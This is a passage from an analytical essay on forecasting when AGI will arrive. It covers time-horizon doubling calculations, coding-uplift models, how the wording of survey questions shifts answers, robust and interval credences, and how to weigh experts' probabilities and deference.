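Seven doublings take 28 months if each takes four months, which is Kokotajlo's estimate of the current rate, or 49 months if each takes seven, METR's average for 2019–2025. Reaching three work-years takes about 8.6 doublings, or 34 months at the four-month rate and 60 months at the seven-month rate.

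Unfortunately, this calculation mixes two measures. The 16 hours is for tasks on which the AI succeeds half the time, while Kokotajlo's requirement is for 80% success. METR found that moving from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon about fivefold, so the comparable starting point is nearer three hours:

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Months, at 4 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
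|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | One work-year | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | Three work-years | 8.6 | 34 | 60 |
| 3.2 hours (80% success, estimated) | One work-year | 9.3 | 37 | 65 |
| 3.2 hours (80% success, estimated) | Three work-years | 10.9 | 43 | 76 |

Counting from spring 2026, the last two rows give dates between spring 2029 and summer 2032. Cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by six months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower one. Using the faster rate instead of the slower one brings it forward by 28 to 33 months. Kokotajlo's median after the change was mid 2028, earlier than any of these dates, because he also expects doublings to get faster and AI to speed up research.

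The starting point is also uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure behind "at least 16 hours" could be much higher. If it were 32 hours, every row would need one fewer doubling. METR could build longer tasks, but it has to pay people to attempt them, and the cost rises exponentially with task length. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have mostly given up on measuring horizons by 2027.

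An even bigger uncertainty is whether doublings will keep taking the same time. When Kokotajlo changed only the December model's assumption that doublings get faster, and held the doubling time constant, his date for the automated coder became five years later, 2034. When he also assumed the recent four-month doubling time, he got 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that the input controlling this acceleration could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

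Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle that input. He built a model with 8 inputs instead of 33 and left time horizons out. Its median for AI automating more than 99% of AI research and development is 2032, so he concluded that the original model's results were fairly robust to simplification. But his inputs were "educated guesses", based on other timeline models and on asking people. If those guesses are too optimistic, his model will be too. He also thought testing the model on past data probably wasn't feasible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

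### Measured inputs and chosen ones

The word "data-driven" can be misleading for models like these, because most of their inputs combine a measurement with a choice:

| Input | What people have measured | What the forecaster still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | Success on METR's tasks, up to about 16 hours | How well those tasks represent work at an AI company |
| Doubling time | The horizons of past models | Which years to count, and so whether to use four months or seven |
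| Future of the trend | Faster growth since 2024 | Whether that is temporary, permanent or the start of further acceleration |
| Required time horizon | Nothing directly | One work-year, three, ten or some other length |
| AI's effect on coding speed | A few studies and staff surveys, with very different results | A current value and a growth rate |
| Revenue | AI companies' past sales | What revenue would go with an automated coder |

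The required horizon is the most awkward of these. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on revenue and one on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

A simple version of the uplift method has only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimates that current uplift is 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be about 20 when an automated coder arrives. So:

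months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

This gives a date around May 2028. If the final uplift has to be 32 instead of 20, the wait grows by less than four months. That is an improvement over time horizons, where a plausible change in the requirement can add years. But the forecast depends heavily on the current uplift, and the evidence for that conflicts. A METR study found uplift of at most 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 on average. With everything else unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months, and an uplift of 4 gives 13.

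One reader asked why any speed-up, however large, would show that a company could do without human coders. In Kwa's model, which measures speed-up across AI research as a whole, a 20-fold speed-up corresponds to automating 95% of the work, and people still do the other 5%. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI will eventually do all the coding. That seems plausible, but the speed-up figures alone aren't enough to predict when.

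Kokotajlo's forecasts from time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without first working out where they led. Still, the agreement is weaker support than three separate forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and ran them through the same model of computing power and research. He had also moved his uplift doubling time towards the views of colleagues he respects. Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs, and the authors accept that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

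### Did the judgement come first?

Some readers of the exchange with titotal thought the AI 2027 model was mostly decorative. One took the forecast seriously only as evidence that people with good track records had short-timeline intuitions, and thought the model added little because the forecasters could have found formulas to fit almost any view. Another reader saw the model as a check on whether the story broke sharply with existing trends, which would be a more modest use than deriving the date but still a worthwhile one. Lifland said that part of the model's purpose was to justify the story's timeline in the limited time available, and that he had probably tuned the inputs towards his beliefs to some extent, though he had tried not to.

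But forecasters have also changed their minds because of the models. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noticed that the new model gave later dates than his intuition did, decided that his intuition was probably wrong, and mostly adopted the model's dates. The AI Futures Project said that improvements to the model had shifted its estimate of when coding would be fully automated by three to five years, more than new evidence about AI had. If the forecasters had adjusted the inputs until they got the dates they wanted, it would be hard to explain why they moved so far from the dates in their own widely read story.

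It is less clear that the forecasting model produced the movement back. Part of it came from faster measured doublings, which outsiders can check, and part came from Kokotajlo's new guess that one work-year would be enough. Opus 4.6's performance may well have justified a lower requirement, but he gave no calculation to get from that performance to one year instead of two, so for this part the formula only converted his impression into months.

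The forecasters don't treat a model's output as their credence either. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave late 2030 for the automated coder, but he put his own median in mid 2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the AI 2027 model, moving December 2028 to 2030, and later thought 2030 looked more accurate. Halstead also lowered his model's probabilities because he found them overconfident. The model gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he published 60% and 80%.

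Readers can now disagree with these forecasts much more specifically than Sotala could with the people who said they had thought about it a lot. A reader who thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of ten work-years instead of one can add 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months if the doubling time stays constant. But a reader who doubts that automating coding will lead to AI that can do most other intellectual work can't express this by changing the required horizon. The AI Futures Project describes its step from research ability to general ability as very rough, and an AGI forecast depends on that step even if the model predicts coding well.

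## How precise and how firm a probability is

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that when forecasters give a single year for AGI's arrival, as they often do, they leave out most of what they believe. He thinks most people should have "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people still disagree and there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter.

### What a single year leaves out

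Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline for AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual work. Early in 2026, its most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the AI would have arrived by then. His median was 2030. He also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within about a year, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Ord divided the same timeline into US presidential terms:

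| Period | Chance that the AI arrives then | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | 100% |

(Kokotajlo moved to earlier dates that November, so the table no longer gives his current view.)

A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord imagines a clever policymaker hearing the forecast and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive, since it could be next year or six terms away. Ord admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast, but prefers it to "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five. The policymaker's conclusion undersells the forecast quite a lot, because someone with no idea wouldn't put 63% on the next seven years.

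Giving a single year as a forecast can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Someone worried about AI says it could transform the world within a few years, and someone more cautious replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's timeline, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. One commenter accepted much of Ord's case but still thought most people should concentrate on the early years, because fewer people are working on them now and AGI would be more dangerous if it came soon. Ord and the commenter could still disagree about what to do even if their timelines were identical.

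Ord also worries that officials will treat a wide range as permission to pick whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

A broad timeline is hard to explain to people who don't think in distributions. A commenter who had been telling friends that AGI "could well be between 2030 and 2040" felt that this sounded pathetically vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is easy to follow, but "can't rule it out" could mean 1% or 30%, and those call for very different preparations. "About a one in five chance in the next five years, and even odds by 2038" is just as short and gives Ord's own view much more exactly.

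Another commenter proposed giving three numbers, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American universities do when they report applicants' test scores. Kokotajlo's would have been roughly 2028, 2030 and 2036. The first commenter replied that three numbers would confuse over 90% of people even more than two. Three numbers also leave out the extremes, so readers couldn't tell from "2028, 2030, 2036" that there was a 10% chance of waiting until after 2050. The proposal also included a five-number version, which adds the 5th and 95th percentiles and would show the extremes to readers willing to take in five numbers.

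### Why *AI 2027* was set in 2027

Many people came across short timelines through *AI 2027*, a story about companies automating AI research whose title names a single year. A commenter on Ord's essay found the choice of year "a bit disingenuous". He said that when the story came out in 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so he thought they should have set it in 2029 or 2030. He expected that once 2027 had passed without disaster, many people would dismiss the authors as always wrong and ignore the danger. Ord expects some of this too, because so many news outlets reported the story as a precise prediction.

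One author replied that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. They used Kokotajlo's dates because they intended the story to represent his view, and giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee. The author thought it was fine to set a scenario in the most likely year, as long as that year fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers were open about it. He conceded that pushing for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's would probably have been reasonable. He also gave some weight to warning people that AGI could come very soon, but wasn't sure this affected the decision.

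Someone else defended the date with a comparison to project planning. A person might expect a project to take six months but, when asked to write out the steps, produce a plan that takes four, because the six months include delays they can't predict individually. Suppose a story has five stages, each with an 80% chance of going to schedule. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that any given stage is the only late one is about 8%. So the most likely story has no delays, even though there is a 67% chance of at least one. Anyone who writes out the most likely sequence of events should therefore expect the real events to take longer.

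This is a good reason to write the story that way, but it doesn't make readers likely to understand it. The commenter pointed out that a story without delays is about things going faster than expected. People who saw only the title couldn't know that the authors thought later dates more likely. The charge of dishonesty seems unfair, because the authors published their medians, but they could have predicted the misunderstanding. By November 2026 they did expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though based on evidence that nobody had when they chose the title.

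### How wording changes the answer

The wording of the question can change a forecast as much as the wording of the answer. Sotala's "23 or 92 years" came from a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues randomly assigned researchers one of two versions of the question. One version asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every *occupation*.

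Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations therefore shouldn't be much later than the date for tasks, if it is later at all. But researchers have given much later dates for occupations every time:

| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
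| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from answers that AI Impacts, the group behind the series, collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis used 1,580 researchers' answers and that the organisers still can't explain the gap. The organisers also think the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the survey found its respondents.

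Grace and colleagues suggest some possible causes. People who got the occupations version had to start by forecasting when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and by naming a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

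A second change to the questions also made a large difference. Some people were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, while others were asked for the chance by set years, such as 20 years ahead. For the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. People quoting the result would not normally think to mention which method was used.

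In a debate about short timelines, the early part of the forecasts matters more than the middle, and the two versions of the question differ much less there. Researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 when asked about tasks and by 2037 when asked about occupations, a gap of 10 years, compared with 69 years at the 50% point. Ten years is still a big difference to someone planning for the next five, but the survey is more informative about the near future than the headline figures suggest.

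People who repeat the results can add to the confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, rightly lists these effects as a weakness of expert surveys. But it describes the tasks question as one about AI that can do the work of most professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than the one in the questionnaire.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had a similar problem, because it first reported an expected share of experts as a plain probability. The institute had asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. An expert could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario or because they thought there was a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute corrected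 the wording after titotal and others objected.

More careful definitions help, but they can make a forecast less useful. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. A commenter complained that people might argue for years about whether this had happened. Ord replied that he cares about how long people have to prepare, and he couldn't find a sharper definition that captured this. If he asked when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, the date might depend on whether the last 1% included jobs that people keep for legal reasons, which has little to do with the danger.

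### Robustness

A group doesn't seem to hold its view very firmly if a small change in the question doubles its average timeline. *Robustness* is how little you would expect a credence to change if its holder learned or thought more, regardless of how high or low the credence is.

Suppose you have flipped one coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and you have never flipped a second coin, which could be biased to any degree. It is reasonable to give both a 50% chance of heads, but only your credence about the first coin is robust. Suppose each coin then lands heads ten times in a row. If you started out thinking every degree of bias equally likely, your credence that the next flip will be heads should rise to about 50.5% for the first coin and 92% for the second.

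You can't know in advance which way a credence will move. If Anna were sure that her credence would be 40% next month, she should move it to 40% today. But she can expect it to change a lot without knowing the direction.

Karnofsky used this idea in his 2016 forecast of transformative AI within 20 years. He put the chance at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness", meaning he was fairly confident that a "maximally thorough investigation" would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more.

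A made-up example shows how the two parts fit together. Suppose he thought such an investigation had a 70% chance of arriving at 20%, a 25% chance of arriving at 5%, and a 5% chance of arriving at 0.5%. His credence today should be the average of these, weighted by how likely they are:

0.70 × 20% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.05 × 0.5% ≈ 15%

Giving only "15%" would leave out the 30% chance that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate below 10%. Karnofsky's wording conveys that possibility, though he didn't say what level of confidence he meant by "fairly".

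He called the 10% fairly stable because he and his colleagues had looked at the question from every angle they could, and he thought it would take at least 6 to 12 months of further work or new information to bring his estimate below 10%. He could also distinguish 10% from lower probabilities, such as the at most 5% he gave to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. He contrasted this with guessing a number because a lower one would feel overconfident.

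These reasons support a slightly different claim from the one about a maximally thorough investigation. A credence can stay the same for a year because the evidence is strong, or because no more evidence is available. Karnofsky wrote in the same post that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the chance of transformative AI in the coming decades. His estimate may therefore have been stable partly because he had run out of things to check, and a much better investigation could still have changed it a lot. Forecasters who call a number robust should say whether they mean that the evidence is strong or that they have no more evidence to examine.

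The label is still useful. In his advice on transparency, Muehlhauser cites Karnofsky's statement as a good example, along with his own estimate of when AI will be able to do most human jobs. Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of 10–120 years away and called the estimate "unstable and uncertain". Without those words, readers might have thought he was sure of the interval's endpoints.

### Should the credence itself be a range?

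Some people would go further and replace the single probability with a range, such as "between 10% and 40% by 2030". Someone with this kind of *interval-valued credence* doesn't think any number in the range is better supported than the others. Muehlhauser's 10–120 years is instead a range of dates, and a person could hold it while giving an exact probability for every year in it.

In an online exchange with AI forecasters, one advocate of less precise forecasts argued that forecasters shouldn't report their intuitions about AGI as if they were accurate to within a few percentage points or a few years. He saw no reason to think they are that accurate, because forecasters get so little feedback on them and people who know the subject still disagree.

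He suggested that if you are choosing an input for a model and can't tell whether the reasons for 40 or for 50 are stronger, you should keep the whole range from 40 to 50. He still thought some answers were better than others. He was willing to call a median of 2060 for AGI unreasonable, because he had read a lot of research on timelines and even conservative projections gave earlier dates. His range should be wider for less familiar subjects, and might be quite narrow for next year's benchmarks.

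An interval can also be updated by applying Bayes' rule to each end. If evidence is three times as likely when AGI is coming by 2030 as when it isn't, a credence of 10–40% becomes 25–67%. The new range is higher but also wider, so relevant evidence doesn't necessarily make an interval more precise.

One forecaster objected that this was an argument against having ordinary probabilities for anything unprecedented, and had little to do with AI. People often make forecasts that rely partly on intuition, and forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unfamiliar events. Direct evidence also shows that fine distinctions can be worth keeping. In a 2018 analysis of 888,328 forecasts about world politics, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that rounding the forecasts into broad categories, like the ones intelligence analysts express with words such as "likely", consistently made them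 less accurate.

Rounding reduces accuracy only if the digits mean something. A common way to score forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and lower is better. If events of some kind really happen with frequency p, and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

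The last term is the penalty for saying q instead of p. Rounding 28% to 30% adds 0.0004, a difference that would take a great many forecasts to detect, while saying 50% adds about 0.05. If the forecaster can't tell 28% from 35%, rounding to 30% adds no penalty on average and may help.

Friedman's forecasters could evidently make finer distinctions than the broad categories allow, on questions whose outcomes they could learn from. The advocate of intervals replied to similar arguments that such records show people can be somewhat precise in some areas, and that it is unclear what this implies for AGI. He seems right, but the lack of feedback about AGI also makes it hard to say how wide the interval should be. Choosing 10–40% over 5–50% takes the sort of fine judgement he distrusts.

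The other common reply is that making a decision requires a single number. Ord thinks a new book takes about five years to have much effect, and gives a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first. He therefore treats a book as keeping 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Suppose an author can only put that chance at 10–40%, so that the book keeps between 60% and 90% of its value. If the author's other option would take effect within a year and do half as much good as the book would without AI, the book is the better choice across the whole interval. But if the other option would do 75% as much good, the book is better only if the chance is below 25%, so the interval doesn't settle the choice. Whichever option the author chooses, they will be acting as if the chance were above or below 25%.

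Some decisions need a single probability, while others need only an upper or lower limit. When a probability interval doesn't settle the decision, its defenders can say that it accurately reflects the evidence, and that an author who picked 20% by feel would only be hiding an arbitrary choice. They may be right about what the author should believe, but that doesn't help the author decide what to do.

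An *AI 2027* co-author agreed that nobody can determine the inputs precisely, but defended exact models as a way of setting out his reasoning. The advocate of intervals replied that if the forecasters think their precision is unjustified, they should publish imprecise numbers. For most listeners, "about 20%, but with more work I could easily end up at 10% or 40%" would probably be enough. It gives decision-makers a number to use and makes clear that they shouldn't rely on the second digit.

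### Knowing what is missing without knowing the date

Some forecasters are much surer about AI's limits than about dates. Sotala distinguishes between knowing what AI still lacks and being able to turn that into a date. For example, a critic of *AI 2027* thought language models needed some equivalent of the way the human brain keeps feeding its own activity back into itself, and that getting this to work would take a breakthrough at least as big as the transformer, the design behind today's models. But he didn't know how long that would take. He described his uncertainty as "in the exponent", meaning roughly that he couldn't tell whether to expect a few years or a few decades.

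Suppose he is right that exactly one such breakthrough is missing, and that breakthroughs like it come at random, on average once every T years. The chance of getting one within four years is:

1 − e^(−4/T)

| Average wait (T) | Chance within four years |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 74% |
| 8 years | 39% |
| 20 years | 18% |
| 50 years | 8% |

People could agree completely about what AI lacks and still hold any of these credences. There have been very few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, so history does little to narrow down T.

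Others in the discussion disputed the gap itself. One thought that AI needed at most one new idea and perhaps none, and pointed to a fairly consistent one-minute *Tom and Jerry* cartoon that researchers had made using the kind of design the critic had in mind. Another expected the cost of a single system for training AI to reach a limit of about $200 billion between 2027 and 2029, after which computing power would grow more slowly. If he is right, each year before the limit has a better chance of producing AGI than each year after it. A timeline would then have an early peak and a long tail, as Kokotajlo's does, but this wouldn't determine how much of the probability belongs in the peak.

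A sceptic who names something AI lacks gives a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. To defend a median of 2045, they also need an argument about how long the missing piece will take to develop. Someone who agrees that it is missing but expects AGI in 2028 needs one too.

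## How far to trust a probability given without its reasons

Listeners often hear only a forecaster's probability. They can still treat it as testimony, because the forecaster may have seen evidence that they haven't. How much they should change their own estimate depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it, and they may not be able to tell what those are.

### Two people who both say 25%

Ivan and Julia each started with a 10% credence in AGI by the end of 2030, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then saw evidence three times as likely to appear if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, which raised their odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. They told their friend Kofi, who also started at 10%, the number but not the evidence.

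If their evidence is independent, Kofi should multiply the two likelihood ratios:

1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a credence of 50%, twice what either of them reported. If he had averaged their numbers, he would have stopped at 25%. But if Ivan and Julia read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, and 25% is the right answer. Several other histories would also lead both of them to say 25%:

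| What is behind the two numbers | Where Kofi should end up |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 50% |
| Overlapping evidence, with Julia's worth a factor of only 1.5 once Kofi has counted Ivan's | 33% |
| The same report | 25% |
| Ivan's evidence, and Julia's decision to copy his number | 25% |
| No evidence, because both of them started at 25% | 10% |

(The last row assumes that Kofi has no reason to prefer their starting point to his own.)

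Kofi can narrow this down by asking each of them what estimate they started from and where their evidence came from. Neither question requires an argument, so even people who can't explain their timelines can often answer.

### Swapping numbers

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to disagree* (1976) proves that two people must have the same credence in a claim if they start with the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have *common knowledge* of each other's credence in the claim. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann thought that two people could achieve this by telling each other their credences, as long as they trusted each other.

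Real forecasters rarely meet these conditions. Anna and Boris started at 20% and 5%, so they could disagree forever even if they trusted each other completely. The theorem also assumes that each person knows what the other could have observed, which is hard to imagine for a subject as broad as AI. So well-informed people can keep disagreeing about timelines without any of them being irrational or dishonest.

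*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people with the same prior will eventually agree just by reporting their credences, updating, and reporting again, if each can distinguish only a finite number of possibilities. For any number of rounds, there is a case where both people repeat the same conflicting numbers until the final round and then agree. The repetition still carries information, because someone who doesn't change their number after hearing the other's can't have seen certain evidence that would have made them change it.

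Kofi could ask Ivan and Julia to talk to each other and then give their probabilities again. If they find their evidence was independent, both should say 50%, and if they had read the same report, both should stay at 25%. He would then know what to believe without hearing any of the evidence, as long as they remember where it came from.

Two people can agree on a probability without having used everything they know between them. Suppose Ivan sees the result of one fair coin flip, Julia sees the result of another, and the question is whether the two coins match. Each says 50% whatever they saw. It is common knowledge that they agree, and they would learn nothing by continuing to exchange probabilities, but if they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer. Something similar could happen with AGI if Ivan knew about a new training method that needs an enormous number of chips,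 and Julia knew that a company had just acquired that many, since neither fact might matter much without the other.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, and that with probability 1 their process reaches the fully informed answer in a single step. For example, if both coins land heads 51% of the time, Ivan will say 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, so Julia can work out what he saw. But a forecaster's "25%" could mean anything from 20% to 30%, and many different sets of evidence could lead to it. Julia couldn't infer the evidence from that number, so the result probably doesn't apply to timelines.

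The process also requires honest reports. *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (2022) explains that honesty is in both people's interest when they only want to know the answer and aren't competing. A chief executive talking to investors doesn't meet these conditions.

### Goldman's tests

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five things a novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

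Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman considers this a reasonable sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters can give those too. A forecaster who states only a number gives novices no answers to compare. Lifland gave them plenty, and someone who scored his exchange with titotal as a debate would have awarded titotal several points. They should then have trusted the *AI 2027* model less, but they shouldn't have concluded that AGI was far away, because a bad argument for a date isn't evidence against that date.

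Counting the experts on each side can be very misleading. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as he is, but a novice who already knows his opinion learns nothing from theirs. More generally, suppose X and Y both believe a claim H. As with any overlapping evidence, what Y's belief adds is its likelihood ratio given X's:

P(Y believes H, given H and that X believes it) / P(Y believes H, given not-H and that X believes it)

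If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence about H. The same is true at 40%, so even if Y often disagrees with X, their agreement adds nothing as long as it doesn't depend on whether X is right.

But Y's agreement can be informative even if Y has no evidence of their own. Y might go through X's reasons, think of objections that X missed, and find that those objections fail. Y was then more likely to agree if X was right than if X was wrong. So if Ivan read only the headline of a report and Julia checked its methods carefully, Kofi should end up somewhat above 25%.

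The philosopher John Pollock suggested that novices should assume experts' opinions are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. This seems clearly true of AI forecasters, many of whom rely on METR's measurements and read each other's forecasts.

An expert's opinion of another expert can be useful even if the first expert's own forecast isn't. Ajeya Cotra once wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and to people like him at METR and Redwood. She said they understood the arguments she thought most important as deeply as she did, and had much more hands-on experience with the most capable AI. A listener who counted her timeline and Greenblatt's as two separate forecasts would be counting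 his twice. But her comment is good evidence that he is worth listening to, because she was well placed to judge how well he understood the arguments.

Formal qualifications help less, because a doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can do machine learning research, and there is no qualification in predicting AGI. Goldman warns that members of a profession can have plenty of credentials and still have doubtful expertise, citing Robyn Dawes's criticism of the mental health professions.

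He thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can often assess them, because many questions that only experts can answer in advance are easy for anyone to answer later. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. The date of AGI will also become obvious eventually, but too late to help anyone choose a forecaster. Novices therefore have to judge forecasters by their earlier predictions on other questions, as Ben Garfinkel did with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

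*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It accepts that novices can't settle an expert dispute by studying the subject themselves, but it also questions whether assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better-justified judgement. That doubt may well be justified if the aim is to choose between Kokotajlo and a sceptic. The tests still help with more modest tasks, such as noticing that five forecasts amount to only two independent ones.

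### Borrowed timelines

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI risk, argues against *deference*, or adopting someone else's judgement without working through the reasons for it. One of his main objections in *Dangers of deference* (2022) is that people who adopt an opinion this way don't get the details that produced it, so they can't update it correctly.

Suppose Dan, who got his 50% from two colleagues, hears that AI has started completing month-long software projects. He should barely change his estimate if his colleagues had expected this by now, but raise it a lot if they had thought it was years away. He doesn't know which they expected, so all he can do is ask them.

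Benson-Tilsen also objects that deference makes groups count the same evidence several times. Suppose Ivan is the only person in his circle with any evidence, and he says 25%. Liam has none and copies him. Mona started at 10%, hears 25% from both, assumes they have independent evidence, and says 50%. Noor also started at 10%. She hears all three numbers and treats them as independent, with likelihood ratios of 3, 3 and 9:

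1/9 × 3 × 3 × 9 = 9

The result is a credence of 90% from evidence that justified 25%, even though nobody lied or made an arithmetical mistake. If people also choose whom to defer to based on how many others already do, as Benson-Tilsen fears, even more people will adopt the most-repeated number.

He thinks this has practical consequences. He said he had talked to more than five funders about enhancing human intelligence, and all of them dismissed the idea because they thought timelines were short. If most of those funders got their timelines from the same few people, the field is relying heavily on those people's judgement and may not have noticed.

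Benson-Tilsen doesn't conclude that people should stop deferring. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he lists questions that people have to answer in ordinary life, such as whether to get a vaccine, what tariffs would do to the economy, and what is really going on at OpenAI. Anyone could become an expert on a few of these, but not on most of them.

Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that people who were going to spend their careers on AI risk could have become experts on its main questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of those questions could take a career, and that he had himself told dozens of newcomers to defer less. A reasonable compromise is for people to investigate more when they have more at stake in the answer. A researcher choosing between a two-year and a ten-year project should probably study the arguments about timelines, while a teacher deciding how much to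 save for retirement can reasonably rely on someone else's view.

Benson-Tilsen's main remedy is for people to say when they are deferring, and to whom. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a long argument about the design of artificial agents. He now wishes he had said he did so mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting, and he knew maths. He thinks the consensus that AGI will arrive within a decade is somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it looks. If people said they expected AGI soon because Alice and Bob did, he could criticise Alice's and Bob's reasons instead of a vague general opinion.

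*Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) adds that people who can't discuss a subject can still say what would make them stop trusting their source. Dan might say that he would stop relying on his colleagues if he learned they had made confident predictions about AI that failed, or if they couldn't answer an obvious objection. A critic could then change Dan's mind without teaching him about AI.

In an online discussion, Benson-Tilsen went further and claimed that many people with short timelines are just repeating sentences that someone else once had a good reason to say. Another participant objected that it is normal to adopt other people's arguments, and that most people first check whether the arguments seem true. By Goldman's analysis, this is a good reply if the check could realistically have led them to disagree. Benson-Tilsen doubted that most people's checks are that serious, because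 the people he has in mind can't have an interesting conversation about the subject and lack, for instance, examples that survive questioning or questions they still consider open. Listeners could ask for such examples and open questions from anyone who says they have looked into the arguments, though people who are just bad at explaining themselves will also fail this test.

### Choosing whom to follow

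Someone who defers still has to choose a source, and the choice largely determines the answer. They would give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if they followed Lifland and colleagues, but even odds by 2042 or 2098, depending on the question, if they followed the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey.

A LessWrong user argued in 2026 that no choice of source is neutral. Following forecasters with good track records means deciding that track records matter most, following company leaders means deciding that inside information does, and following the typical LessWrong user means trusting that community's way of reasoning. He had once thought that he couldn't choose between the well-known forecasters because they were all cleverer and better informed than he was. He had even considered, half seriously, picking one by rolling a die and planning his career around that person's forecast.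 He came to think that this reasoning let him feel humble and rigorous without ever forming a view, and that deferring well requires some thought about AI itself.

He is right that listeners can't avoid using their own judgement. Even averaging many forecasts requires someone to decide which ones to include and how much weight to give each. But choosing a source is easier than predicting when AGI will arrive. A listener who knows little about AI can see that someone who has spent years on timelines has probably considered more than a professor who has thought about them for twenty minutes. The listener can also see that the first person has more to lose by admitting a mistake.

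### Independent impressions

An *independent impression* is the probability a person would give based on their own reasoning, before adjusting for what other people believe. Whether forecasts include this adjustment matters a good deal to a listener who wants to combine several of them.

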